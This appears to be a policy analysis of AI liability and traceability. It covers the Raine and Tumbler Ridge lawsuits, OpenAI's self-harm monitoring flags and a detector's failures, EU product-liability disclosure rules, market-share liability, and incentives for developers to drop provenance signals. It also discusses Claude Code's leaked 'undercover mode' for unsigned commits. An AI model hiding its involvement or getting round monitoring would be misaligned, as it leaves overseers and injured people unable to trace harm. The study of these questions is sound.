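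OpenAI's choice of baseline also affected how large the improvement looked. On its automated test of difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, the new version of GPT-5 gave acceptable responses 91% of the time, up from 77% for the previous version. OpenAI could correctly describe this as a rise of 14 percentage points or as a cut of about 60% in unacceptable responses, from 23% to 9%, though the second description sounds much better.

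The timing was less clearly to OpenAI's advantage. Before the post appeared, the parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide, had sued the company, so ChatGPT's effect on vulnerable users was already a public issue. OpenAI may have published partly to show that it was acting on the problem. If so, its openness explains only part of the extra attention it received, because some of that attention would have come anyway.

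Amazon was equally free to explain itself but hardly did. Pfefferkorn points out that a few sentences about training data, known images and false positives would have prevented months of confusion. Without them, the public was left with a much worse impression of Amazon's products than the facts supported. A company that scanned just as widely but reported more clearly might have escaped some of the blame Amazon received.

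After the explanation came out, Pfefferkorn credited Amazon with trying to keep abuse material out of its models and thought it unfair that people had seen its products as unusually dangerous. But Pfefferkorn also called it irresponsible to send NCMEC so many useless or wrong reports.

Companies can frame their own disclosures, which probably makes disclosing less damaging, but journalists still chose a different emphasis in OpenAI's case. An experiment could test whether such coverage makes readers trust a company less. Researchers could show people the same finding about a fictional chatbot, telling some that the developer had published it and others that a journalist had uncovered it. A third group could read about a developer that had released no data. If the third group trusted its developer most, people would be rewarding silence. If the first group did, openness would have a benefit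 that doesn't appear in incident counts.

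## How logs and other traces affect liability

An editor can add a company to an incident database on the strength of a newspaper article. Someone who sues the company has to prove much more. The details vary by country and type of claim, but a claimant usually needs four things:

- An identified defendant that the court can order to pay.
- A defect in the product, or a breach, meaning that the defendant failed to do something the law required.
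- Causation, meaning that the defect or breach led to the harm.
- Damage of a kind the law compensates, such as an injury.

Suppose a hosted chatbot, one that runs on the developer's servers, tells a man that he can safely double the dose of his heart medicine, and he ends up in hospital. The developer keeps a log of the conversation that includes his user account, the time, the model version and the exact reply. His lawyer can demand the log during discovery, the stage of a US lawsuit when each side must hand over relevant evidence.

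Suppose he got the same advice from an open-weight model, which anyone can download, running on his own computer. The developer has no record of the conversation. If the computer still holds the model file and the saved chat, they may be nearly as useful as the hosted log. If he has wiped the computer, he has only his memory of the conversation. The developer can also argue that someone else retrained the model after its release and introduced the fault.

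| What the claimant needs | Hosted chatbot with retained conversations | Open-weight model on a private computer |
|---|---|---|
| Defendant | Account records | The model file, if it survives |
| Defect or breach | Exact replies, model version, safety flags | Saved chats, if any, and proof that nobody altered the model |
| Causation | Times of messages, to compare with later events | The same, if the program saved them |
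| Damage | Medical records | Medical records |

Watermarks and commit trailers mainly help identify the defendant. A SynthID mark can link a fake image to OpenAI, but it doesn't show who asked for the image or whether OpenAI's safeguards were unreasonably weak. A "Co-authored-by: Claude" trailer links a tool to a flawed commit without recording what the programmer asked for or checked.

### Safety flags as evidence in Raine v. OpenAI

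In August 2025, Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI over his suicide that April at age 16. Their suit relied heavily on his conversations with ChatGPT. Their lawyers at Edelson PC write in the *First Amended Complaint* that if the parents had not searched Adam's devices, OpenAI's role "would have remained hidden forever". OpenAI might still have had the conversations, but nobody would have known to ask for them.

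The lawyers allege that OpenAI's monitoring software flagged 377 messages for self-harm, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. Flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025. The lawyers also count 213 mentions of suicide by Raine and 1,275 by ChatGPT. They argue that OpenAI could see the crisis developing and did not stop the conversations. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death.

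Evidence of what a developer knew matters more for some claims than for others. In California, a claimant can win a design-defect claim without proving that the maker knew of the danger. A negligence claim depends on what a reasonable company would have foreseen. Punitive damages, which go beyond compensation, require worse conduct, such as a conscious disregard for people's safety. According to eWeek's *Lawsuit Alleges OpenAI Relaxed ChatGPT Guardrails Before Teen's Death*, the family's amended complaint alleges "intentional misconduct" instead of "reckless indifference". This change makes proof of what OpenAI knew more important to the case.

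Of the 377 flagged messages, 196 were flagged with a confidence of 50% or lower, which weakens the flags as proof of what OpenAI knew. A court would also have to decide whether a company "knows" something that its software has calculated but no employee has read. The last photograph Raine uploaded showed a noose but scored 0% for self-harm. The family can use that score as evidence that the detector was defective, while OpenAI can use it to argue that it had no warning at that moment.

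It also matters when the software produced the scores, which discovery should establish. The lawyers say OpenAI's systems tracked the conversations in real time, but they attribute the 0% score to the company's Moderation API, which outside programmers can also use. Someone with the chats from Raine's devices could have run them through that tool after his death. Scores produced that way would be evidence of what OpenAI could have detected, but not of what it knew.

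The lawyers also use OpenAI's publications. They cite its GPT-5 safety report, in which GPT-4o, the older model Raine used, scored 100% on a self-harm test with single questions but 73.5% with longer conversations. They treat an OpenAI blog post as an admission because it acknowledged that safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. The family could have hired experts to run similar tests, but OpenAI's publications spared them that work and are harder for OpenAI to dispute.

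### Lawsuits over what monitoring had found

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at the local secondary school. OpenAI's safety system had flagged the shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025 for conversations about gun violence. OpenAI closed the account without telling the police, and the shooter opened another.

Victims' families filed the first seven suits against OpenAI over the Tumbler Ridge shooting. Chiang (2026, *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting*) reported 30 more in September from people who had worked or studied at the school. The provincial government then sued OpenAI over its failure to notify the authorities (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*). By 19 November the total was 41 (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler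 Ridge shooting lawsuits*).

OpenAI admits that it banned the first account. The plaintiffs allege that two employees who reviewed the account saw a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities. OpenAI has said it concluded the case did not meet its threshold for telling the police.

One plaintiff, Mark Stacey, compares OpenAI to a psychotherapist. In Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California (1976), California's Supreme Court held that therapists may have a duty to protect people whom their patients threaten. Stacey argues that ChatGPT played a role similar to a therapist's for the shooter. OpenAI replies that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist, that it had no duty to warn, and that the First Amendment protects conversations with chatbots, as it does books and video games.

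In an earlier case against the chatbot company Character.AI, a judge rejected the free-speech argument and let most of the family's claims proceed, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*. That early ruling did not decide whether Character.AI had caused a death, and it does not bind the judge in the Tumbler Ridge cases.

OpenAI has also tried to move the Tumbler Ridge suits to British Columbia, arguing that the witnesses and records are there (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). The plaintiffs answer that nearly everyone who reviewed the account worked in California, and that British Columbia's wrongful death rules could leave some families with little compensation. The value of a log as evidence therefore depends partly on which country's law applies.

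On 3 December the judge decided a narrower question, whether the shooter's chat logs should stay secret. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that OpenAI had not given specific, compelling reasons for secrecy, so the judge ordered most of the logs to be released on 8 December. Conversations about weapons and explosives will stay sealed for now. OpenAI also failed to show that the Stored Communications Act, a US privacy law, applies to ChatGPT. The judge did not decide whether OpenAI is liable.

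The release could still affect how the public sees OpenAI, because journalists will be able to quote the conversations whatever the court later decides. OpenAI is also resisting disclosure in Canada. The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) describes the company's court challenge to an order from British Columbia's privacy commissioner to produce documents.

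In a suit over an April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, the widow of a man who died in the attack says ChatGPT helped the shooter plan it. OpenAI answers that it had no way of knowing about the plan and no legal obligation to alert anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. She replies that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

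Monitoring weakened one of OpenAI's possible defences in the Tumbler Ridge cases. The company had reviewed and banned the attacker's account eight months before the attack, so it is harder for it to argue that it did not know about the risk. The size of any traceability penalty in these cases depends largely on whether courts hold companies responsible only for threats they actually found, or also for threats a reasonable company should have found. Under the first rule, a company that never looks will be safer from lawsuits than one that looks and misjudges a case. Failing to look offers much less protection under the second.

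Eight state attorneys general also filed separate suits against OpenAI on 14 October, according to Bernard and Hendrix (2026) in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. The states allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. As of 18 October, no court had tested those allegations.

The number of lawsuits is also a poor measure of harm. One shooting led to 41 of these suits. The eight states used the same outside lawyers, and their complaints share long identical passages. A researcher who counted each filing as an incident would add 49 incidents to OpenAI's total for one shooting and one coordinated campaign.

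### Records that help the developer and records that disappear

OpenAI and Adam Raine's parents both rely on his conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI argues that a full reading of the chats shows that ChatGPT did not cause his death, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI says the chatbot told him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he described having had suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it. OpenAI could not make this argument without a complete log, though the family can answer that 100 correct replies don't excuse the dangerous ones.

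Suppose a user keeps screenshots of three terrible replies from a conversation that also contained 100 good ones. If the developer has deleted the conversation, the jury sees only the three screenshots. Logs can also clear a developer completely, for instance by proving that a screenshot is fake or that another company's model wrote the reply.

Deleting records can also lead to penalties. In US federal courts, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure covers electronic evidence that a party should have preserved because it was in a lawsuit or could expect one. If the party failed to take reasonable steps, and the evidence is gone for good, the consequences depend on harm and intent:

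- If the loss damages the other side's case, the judge can order measures to repair the damage, such as allowing extra evidence about what happened.
- If the party meant to keep the evidence from the other side, the judge can tell the jury to presume that it was unfavourable, or even decide the case against that party.

A company that relies on automatic deletion can be penalized for failing to preserve evidence, as Google was in an antitrust suit by the game company Epic Games. Google had let employees decide whether to save their internal chats, and unsaved ones were deleted after 24 hours. In 2023 the judge found that Google had failed to preserve evidence. The judge told the jurors they could infer that the missing chats would have hurt Google's case, and they found for Epic.

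The rule does not require a company to create records, or to keep them before a lawsuit is foreseeable. Suppose a developer deletes every conversation after 30 days. If an injured user's lawyer writes on day 10, the developer has to save the conversation. If the letter arrives on day 45, the conversation is already gone, and the developer has probably broken no rule unless it had an earlier reason to expect a suit. A developer that never stores conversations faces even less risk under the rule. State courts, including the one hearing the Raine case, have their own rules, but they too mostly punish the loss of evidence that someone had a duty to keep.

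### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) puts more pressure on companies to produce evidence. It makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products without proof of fault, and it explicitly treats software as a product. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that isn't used only for work, and damage to data that isn't used for work at all. A flaw in AI-written code that costs a company money would usually fall outside it.

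The disclosure rules work in stages:

1. The claimant brings a case and presents enough evidence to make it plausible.
2. The court orders the developer to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal, within limits that protect trade secrets and keep the request proportionate.
3. If the developer fails to do so, the court presumes that the product was defective.
4. The claimant still has to prove damage and causation, but the court presumes causation if the damage is typical of the defect.
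5. The developer can try to rebut either presumption.

The man who took too much heart medicine could therefore ask for the log of his conversation. If the developer had it and refused to hand it over, the court would presume a defect. The law firm CMS expects that some manufacturers will be tempted to disclose huge amounts of material in response. But courts can require a company to present its evidence in an understandable form, so overwhelming the claimant with raw logs may not work.

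The directive penalises withholding a record more clearly than failing to make one, because the duty to disclose covers only evidence "at the defendant's disposal". A developer that kept no logs could say it had nothing to disclose, and the presumption for non-disclosure might not apply. A court must also presume a defect or causation if technical complexity makes the proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or causal link is likely, but even that likelihood may be hard to show without a log.

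Disclosure also comes too late to help a claimant who doesn't know whom to sue. The proposed AI Liability Directive, a separate law on fault-based claims, would have let people seek some evidence before suing, but the European Commission withdrew it. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) discusses the gaps this left and the renewed calls for AI liability rules.

The revised directive does help some claimants who can't identify the manufacturer. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the claimant can also sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative. If the claimant can't identify any such company in the EU, they can ask a distributor to name one, or to name its own supplier. A distributor that doesn't do so within a month becomes liable itself. A shop selling an AI toy from an unknown maker would therefore have a strong reason to keep records of its suppliers.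 The three-year deadline for suing doesn't start until the claimant knows, or should know, whom to sue, although claims generally expire after ten years.

None of this helps much with a free model that a hobbyist posts online, because the directive doesn't cover free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A company that builds the model into a product it sells can still be liable for that product.

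The rules apply to products that reach the EU market after 8 December 2026. Older products stay under the previous directive, from 1985. A chatbot service may have launched years before the cutoff and received a new model after it. Which directive applies then probably depends on whether a court considers the updated version a new product.

EU countries have until 9 December to put the directive into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. Austria will probably be late. Januschewsky (2026) found in *Neue Produkthaftung* that its government had consulted on a draft but had not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December. A claimant generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company. If Austria misses the deadline, its courts would have to interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they could, but Austrians might have to wait for the full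 benefit of the new presumptions.

### When nobody can identify the maker

US courts have occasionally let people recover damages without proving which defendant hurt them. In Summers v. Tice (1948), Summers was hunting quail with two other men, who both fired in his direction. Pellets hit him in the eye and lip, but he couldn't prove whose gun they came from. The California Supreme Court held that both men had been negligent and that each had to prove he had not caused the injury, a rule known as alternative liability. Neither could, so each was liable for the full damages.

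In Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories (1980), Judith Sindell alleged that she had developed cancer because her mother took DES, a synthetic hormone that doctors prescribed to prevent miscarriage. About 200 companies had made the drug, and she could not find out which one had supplied her mother. The California Supreme Court refused to apply the rule from Summers, because the company responsible might not be among the defendants.

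The court created market-share liability. If Sindell sued companies that together had a substantial share of the relevant DES market, each would have to pay a share of her damages equal to its share of that market, unless it proved that it had not made the DES her mother took. In Brown v. Superior Court (1988), the same court confirmed that each company owes only its own share, so the victim is not compensated for the shares of any companies missing from the case.

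AI developers could face the same problem. Suppose companies A, B and C have 50%, 30% and 20% of a market for chatbots. Their products are equally safe and together cause 100 injuries, each worth $100,000. Victims can identify A in 90% of its cases, B in 50% and C in 10%. That gives 45 identified cases for A, 15 for B and 2 for C, and leaves 38 without a known maker. Of those 38, A caused 5, B caused 15 and C caused 18. Assume that every identified case succeeds:

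| Rule for the 38 unidentified cases | A pays | B pays | C pays | Victims bear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No compensation | $4.50m | $1.50m | $0.20m | $3.80m |
| Joint liability, with all the money collected from A | $8.30m | $1.50m | $0.20m | $0 |
| Division by market share | $6.40m | $2.64m | $0.96m | $0 |
| Division by market share after A's logs rule it out in 33 cases | $4.75m | $3.63m | $1.62m | $0 |
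| Harm each company caused | $5.00m | $3.00m | $2.00m | – |

Without apportionment, the victims bear most of the $2 million in harm that C caused, because C pays only $200,000. A pays for nearly all of the harm it caused.

Joint liability compensates every victim but can make A pay far more than it should. A could seek contributions from B and C, but it would have to collect the money itself. Applying joint liability here also stretches the rule in Summers, where both possible culprits had been negligent towards the same victim.

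Dividing the unidentified cases by market share narrows the gap between the companies but overcharges A, the most traceable one. A has already paid for 45 of its 50 injuries, and it now pays for half of the remaining 38, though it caused only 5 of them. In total, it pays $1.4 million more than the harm it caused. C pays more than before but still less than half of what it should. A fair division would use each company's actual share of the unidentified cases, but those shares are unknown.

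Good logs could protect A. In the fourth row, A proves that it had no part in the 33 cases that B and C caused, and the court divides those between B and C in proportion to their market shares. All three companies then share the other 5 cases. Each company's payments come much closer to the harm it caused. This works only if A's logs are complete enough to prove that it did not produce the harmful output, and if the victim has enough of that output for A to search for it.

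### Why the doctrine fits AI systems poorly

Market-share liability made sense for DES because the companies sold essentially the same drug. Chatbots differ in their training, safeguards and users. If C's chatbot caused three times as much harm per use as the others, it would cause about 43% of the injuries with only 20% of the market. Dividing damages by market share would then favor the company with the most dangerous product, since C would pay for less than half of the harm its chatbot caused.

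Market shares would be hard to establish. OpenAI's share might differ depending on whether it is measured by web visits, messages or revenue. Homework help and voice cloning are also different markets. Shares for open-weight models would be even harder to estimate, because these models leave the fewest records of use and one download could serve a single hobbyist or a company with a million customers.

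Courts would also be unable to reach some makers. If C were an anonymous programmer who had retrained an open model and disappeared, the victims in the example would not recover C's $960,000 share under the rule in Brown. Under a joint rule, A and B would pay most or all of that share, though the main difference between them and C might be that a court could find them.

Courts have been reluctant to extend the doctrine even to physical products. Many have refused to apply it to asbestos products because these differ in how dangerous they are. In Hamilton v. Beretta (2001), New York's highest court refused to apply it to handguns, partly because guns are not interchangeable and investigators can often identify the maker of a gun that caused an injury. A judge could reason the same way about AI systems, since only some of them can be identified. The lawsuits against OpenAI over Raine's death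 and the two shootings don't test whether the doctrine applies to AI, because the plaintiffs know which chatbot was involved.

The closest AI equivalent to DES might be a group of apps that all run the same unmodified open-weight model. If the model had a dangerous flaw and a victim couldn't remember which app gave the advice, the products would at least be similar. But the victim would know who developed the model and could sue that developer directly, so market shares would matter only for dividing responsibility among the apps.

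## Whether developers remove provenance signals in response

A developer that pays more because its systems are easy to identify can reduce the cost by making them safer or by making them harder to identify. The second option may be much cheaper, because removing an identifying line from commit messages is a small change to a program, while preventing the flaws in the commits could take years of research.

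### When a signal pays for itself

In the simplest model, what a developer can expect to pay depends on three quantities:

expected liability = identification rate × harms × cost per identified harm

Suppose a developer's system causes 200 harms a year, people trace 20% of them to the developer, and each traced harm costs the developer $100,000. The developer pays for 40 harms, or $4 million. If a provenance signal raised the traced share to 80% and the system still caused 200 harms, the developer would pay for 160 of them, or $16 million. With the signal, its liability would fall below $4 million only if the system caused fewer than 50 harms, since 80% of 50 is 40.

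A signal may well prevent some harm, because logs help a developer find faults and may discourage users from misusing the system. But a 75% reduction is a lot to expect. Suppose the signal prevents 50 of the 200 harms, and each harm costs its victim $100,000. The public gains $5 million a year, but the developer pays for 120 harms and its bill rises by $8 million. It would adopt the signal voluntarily only if the other benefits, such as sales to customers who want an audit trail, were worth more than $8 million a year.

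The break-even point depends on how traceable the developer already is:

| Identification rate without the signal | Harms charged without the signal | With the signal (80%), harms must fall below |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40 | 50 |
| 40% | 80 | 100 |
| 60% | 120 | 150 |
| 75% | 150 | 187.5 |

A company whose products people already recognise has little to lose by adding provenance signals. Developers that are hard to identify now have the strongest incentive to leave them out, but their signals would add the most information.

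By the same arithmetic, a developer with 200 harms and an 80% identification rate could cut its bill from $16 million to $4 million by removing the signal and returning to a 20% rate. It would save money as long as harms stayed below 800.

The model assumes that a traced harm has the same consequences for the developer with or without the signal. That may be wrong, because a developer can use a complete log to defeat a false claim or show that it took reasonable care. The model also assumes that developers know their identification rates, which they probably don't.

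### Arlen's model of corporate monitoring

Legal scholars have studied a similar problem in corporate crime. *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (Arlen, 1994) argues that making companies liable for their employees' crimes can discourage companies from looking for those crimes. *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman, 1997) restates the argument with a numerical example.

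When a company must pay a fine for every detected offence, monitoring its employees can increase the fines it expects to pay. Monitoring deters some offences but makes the authorities more likely to learn of those that still happen. Suppose that without monitoring, five employees break the law and the authorities detect one offence in five, so the company expects to pay one fine. If monitoring reduces the number of offenders to three but the authorities then detect half of the offences, the company expects to pay one and a half fines, plus the cost of the monitoring.

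The company is better off not monitoring, however large the fine is. Doubling the fine gives it more reason not to monitor, because the extra liability from monitoring also doubles.

This result assumes that the company maximises profit, that the fine is the same whether or not the company monitored, and that monitoring doesn't prevent every offence. It also assumes some chance that the authorities will obtain what the company finds, for instance through a subpoena. The example also assumes that the company gains nothing from the offences and chooses between proper monitoring and none.

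The incentive reverses if monitoring deters enough offences. Arlen and Kraakman give a second example in which monitoring reduces offences from five to two and raises the detection rate only to one in three. The company then expects to pay two-thirds of a fine instead of a whole one, so it will monitor if monitoring costs less than a third of a fine. The incentive is still weak, because preventing three offences saves the company only a third of a fine.

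It also reverses if the law rewards monitoring. Suppose a company that monitors properly owes nothing, while one that doesn't pays a fine of twice the cost of monitoring. In the first example, a company that didn't monitor would expect one fine, so monitoring would halve its costs. Courts would have to know what proper monitoring is, and if they set the standard too low or too high, companies would monitor too little or too much.

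Arlen and Kraakman distinguish monitoring from measures that make an offence harder to commit without affecting the chance of detection. Ordinary strict liability encourages such measures. It would give an AI developer good reason to train its model to refuse dangerous requests, because that reduces harm without changing the identification rate. But the developer might avoid keeping logs that would show when the training had failed.

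Monitoring deters employees because it can expose them personally, but a watermark that identifies only the generator doesn't expose the person who used it. Such a watermark probably deters little misuse, while making the developer much easier to name. Logs tied to a user's account should deter more misuse.

### Pouliot and Sumner's model of food traceability

Food economists appear to have reached the opposite conclusion. *Traceability, Liability, and Incentives for Food Safety and Quality* (Pouliot and Sumner, 2008) models a chain of farms, marketing firms and consumers in which either a farm or a marketer can make the food unsafe. In the model, more traceability raises liability costs for farms and marketers, which gives them an incentive to supply safer food.

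The earlier formula shows why. Suppose an AI developer could prevent one harm by spending $50,000 on a repair, and the harm would cost the developer $100,000 if someone traced it to the developer's system. The repair isn't worth making at an identification rate of 20%, because it saves an expected $20,000, but it is worth making at a rate of 80%, when the expected saving rises to $80,000.

The food safety result depends on the increase in traceability coming from outside the firms, such as from a government requirement. The firms choose how safe to make their food but not how traceable to make it. In Arlen's model, the company can decide not to create the evidence. The two results are therefore compatible, and the incentive for safety can become an incentive for concealment once a company controls its own traceability. The developer with 200 harms and an 80% identification rate would have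 to prevent 150 of them to save as much as it could by removing its signal.

Pouliot and Sumner also find that safety declines as the number of farms and marketers grows, and that imperfect tracing weakens the incentives from liability. A chain of companies makes tracing harder. If consumers can name the marketer in half of cases, and the marketer can name the farm in 60% of those, people can trace only 30% of the farm's harms to it. The developer of a model that runs inside another company's chatbot is in a position similar to the farm's.

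US regulatory programmes link only about 0.5% of acute foodborne illnesses to a food and the company that supplied it, according to *"Free Riders" and Weak Economic Incentives to Control Foodborne Pathogens* (Roberts, 2015). That is about 239,000 of the 47.8 million such illnesses each year. If a company at this average made its products ten times as traceable, it would have to prevent more than 90% of the illnesses it caused to reduce its liability.

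The USDA Economic Research Service suggests that food companies may avoid traceability, along with specific safety guarantees that would expose them to more liability, because even the most careful producer can have a safety problem.

### Visual Studio Code's changing default

The models predict what a company would do if liability were its main concern. There is no documented case of an AI developer removing a provenance signal because of harm counts. Developers have withdrawn signals, withheld them or let users turn them off, but the known reasons are different.

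Microsoft's reversal in Visual Studio Code (VS Code) is the clearest case of a developer withdrawing a provenance signal. In March 2026, GitHub (2026) listed "AI coauthor attribution" among the new features of version 1.110. The feature adds a "Co-authored-by: Copilot" trailer to commits with AI-generated code, and at first users had to turn it on. On 16 April the VS Code team approved changing the default from "off" to "all", which covered any use of AI, including inline suggestions. It's FOSS's *Typical Microsoft! Turns Out VS Code Was Adding Copilot* describes the sequence.

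| VS Code version | Default for crediting Copilot |
|---|---|
| 1.110 | Off |
| 1.117 | All AI-assisted commits |
| 1.118 | Chat and agent use only |
| 1.119 | Off |

The entry for 1.118 comes from a brief test by heise online's *WTF*, on a Mac.

Users objected almost at once. The editor added the trailer after they had finished the commit, so they couldn't see it in the message window and delete it. Some reported that it appeared even though they had disabled all AI features. In the Hacker News discussion *VS Code v1.117.0 automatically adds GitHub Copilot as your co author*, adithyassekhar complained that Copilot was credited on work done without it, then traced the credit to an inline suggestion that had fixed a typo. Another user got a trailer after autocomplete changed one variable name. Some of the disputed credits were therefore false, and others accurately recorded trivial help.

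Dmitriy Vasyura, who had approved the change, apologised for turning the feature on without enough checking and said the aim was to support something some customers expected. Microsoft then corrected the detection of AI use and set the default back to off.

Accuracy explains part of the reversal. Windows Central's *This could cost people their jobs* reports that Vasyura attributed it to the bug, not the backlash. But fixing the detection would have stopped the false credits, and Microsoft also stopped adding correct ones by default, which suggests that the complaints mattered too.

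The complaints were mostly about consent and how the trailer made users look. The user whose comment gave Windows Central its headline feared appearing to use an AI tool that an employer hadn't approved. The Decoder's *Microsoft caught sneaking "Co-Authored-by Copilot" into VS Code commits* also mentions worries about copyright.

Vulnerability counts do not appear as a reason in any of these accounts. Many users suspected that Microsoft wanted more credit for Copilot to inflate its usage figures. If they were right, the company saw the trailer as an advertisement and expected being named to bring more benefit than blame. One Hacker News commenter did joke that a tool claiming co-authorship for a comma should share responsibility for the bugs.

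### The default as a natural experiment

Whatever Microsoft's reasons, the change could show how much a provenance signal affects a count, because Copilot's models and users probably changed little in the few weeks that the default was on. Georgia Tech's Vibe Security Radar normally misses flaws from inline suggestions, but during those weeks many commits with such suggestions carried a trailer that it could find.

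Suppose the tracker normally finds 3 Copilot flaws in code written over three weeks, all from the autonomous coding agent, and misses another 30 caused by inline suggestions in the same period. If the new default added a trailer to 30% of the commits containing those 30 flaws, the tracker would find 9 more. Copilot's count would rise from 3 to 12 even though its code was no worse.

Researchers would need a comparison group, since use of every coding tool was growing. Claude Code would be a reasonable choice because the VS Code setting didn't affect it. If Claude Code's count grew by half over the same period, they would expect Copilot's to grow from three to 4.5. A count of 12 would be about 2.7 times that, and the excess would be an estimate of the trailer's effect. Copilot's coding agent offers a second comparison, because it signs its commits whatever the editor's default is.

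The two changes after April strengthen the test. The default in version 1.118 left out inline suggestions, so Copilot's count should have fallen partway in code written with that version and returned to its old level in code written with 1.119. A coincidental rise in flaws probably wouldn't follow this pattern.

The main difficulty is that the counts are small. If the normal count is three flaws, chance alone would produce seven or more about 3% of the time, so the tracker could detect a tripling but would probably miss a rise of 50%. To compare versions fairly, researchers would also have to count only flaws found within a fixed period after each commit, such as 12 months, so the results would not be ready until well into 2027.

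The false trailers could also lead the tracker to attribute a programmer's own mistakes to Copilot, because it uses trailers to identify who wrote the code. Researchers could estimate the size of this error by asking a sample of programmers whether they had used Copilot for the commits in question.

They would also have to collect the signed commits themselves to calculate flaws per commit. Horikawa and colleagues have a large set of Copilot commits from these months, but they identified the commits by the coding agent's account, so the set excludes those that programmers made in VS Code with a Copilot trailer.

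### Optional trailers in Claude Code and Cursor

Claude Code adds a co-author trailer by default, and users can turn it off with one line in a settings file. An organisation's administrators can also apply settings to every employee's computer, and employees can't override them. A large company could use this to remove the trailer from thousands of programmers' work in a single step, or to make sure nobody removes it.

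The blog VelvetShark, which explains how to turn the trailer off, gives ordinary reasons for doing so: a programmer may want to be the sole author of a personal project, may have rules to follow at work, or may not want an AI tool in their GitHub contribution graph. One participant in the Hacker News discussion felt "exposed" by Claude's trailers and had rewritten a project's whole commit history to remove them.

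Cursor started adding its trailer by default later than Claude Code did, and its users reacted much as VS Code's had. In the forum thread *Co-author added without consent and can't be turned off!?*, users called the trailer marketing and complained about having to clean up their commit histories. One warned that an unknown co-author in a private project could cause trouble with security audits and regulatory compliance. Another said the credit would be embarrassing on a contribution to an open-source project whose maintainer disliked AI.

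Cursor's staff kept the default and pointed users to a setting that turns the trailer off. The setting didn't cover every way of making a commit, so one user posted a short script that deleted the trailer automatically.

Some users in the thread wanted the trailer gone, but one hoped it would show whether careless use of AI was letting bad code into a project. Such tracing could raise Cursor's vulnerability count, but the company left the trailer on.

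Cursor gives users less control over its cloud agents, which run on its own servers. A staff member said in *Autonomous Commit Attribution* that these agents add the credit by design and that users had no way to turn it off. A later reply in *Commit attribution opt-out ignored* confirmed that the setting for local work doesn't affect cloud agents. If Cursor were trying to hide its role in flawed code, it would be unlikely to require credit on the work its agents do with the least supervision.

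Most of the pressure to remove trailers therefore comes from users, and much of it reflects stigma against AI use. In *Allow disabling "Made-with: Cursor" commit trailer*, a user explained that some teams forbid any mention of AI tools in commits. Horikawa and colleagues describe a contribution to an open-source media player that changed 95 files and added 8,770 lines. The maintainer rejected it as probably AI-generated, although it carried no agent's signature and the contributor said AI had supplied only autocompletion. More than 240 users endorsed the maintainer's comment. If suspicion alone can provoke this reaction, a programmer has good reason to delete an explicit credit.

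Removing traces of an AI tool can lower the tool's recorded count, whatever the user's motive. When OpenClaw's programmers removed most traces of the AI tools they had used, those tools' identification rates fell, even though no AI company had asked for the removal. An AI developer can benefit from users' dislike of trailers just by offering a setting to turn them off. Deliberate blame avoidance is therefore hard to detect, because a company could offer that setting either to reduce its recorded flaws or to please its customers.

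### Unsigned commits by Anthropic employees

On 31 March 2026, Anthropic accidentally published about 500,000 lines of Claude Code's source code. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* that the company confirmed the leak and blamed a packaging error.

Programmers who read the code found an "undercover mode". *Inside Claude Code* reports that the mode lets the tool commit files to public repositories without a signature or any other sign of its involvement. AkitaOnRails (2026) found that the mode applies to Anthropic's employees and describes its purpose as keeping the tool from accidentally revealing internal information in commits and pull requests.

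Secrecy is a believable motive. Claude Code's trailer names the model, so an employee testing an unreleased one could reveal its existence with a single commit. *Inside Claude Code* suggests that the mode may help Anthropic test advanced models. But the company could have hidden a model's name without removing every sign of AI, by using a trailer that said only "Claude". Anthropic may have found it safer to remove everything, or its employees may have wanted to avoid the hostility that AI-written contributions can attract.

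The leaked code doesn't point to blame avoidance in particular as the motive. The mode covers only Anthropic's employees, who probably write a tiny share of the public code produced with Claude Code. Hiding the tool's role in their commits would hardly change its vulnerability count, since the ordinary trailer marks everyone else's. It could still bias a study of Anthropic's own contributions, because flaws in those commits would look like human mistakes.

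### OpenAI's text watermark

OpenAI had a working watermark for ChatGPT's text but for years chose not to use it. The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2024 that the tool had been ready for about a year and was 99.9% effective on long enough passages. In a company survey, nearly 30% of ChatGPT users had said they would use ChatGPT less if OpenAI added a watermark and a rival didn't.

Losing users is a different cost from liability. If 30% of users had left, the lost business could have outweighed any plausible saving from reduced harm, even if nobody had blamed OpenAI for any text. The survey question also shows that this loss depends heavily on competitors, because users would have less reason to leave if every chatbot had a watermark.

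OpenAI gave other reasons in public. People could defeat the watermark by translating the text or having another model reword it, and the company worried about stigmatising people who use ChatGPT to help them write in a second language. Both concerns are reasonable, though they also supported the decision that was better for business.

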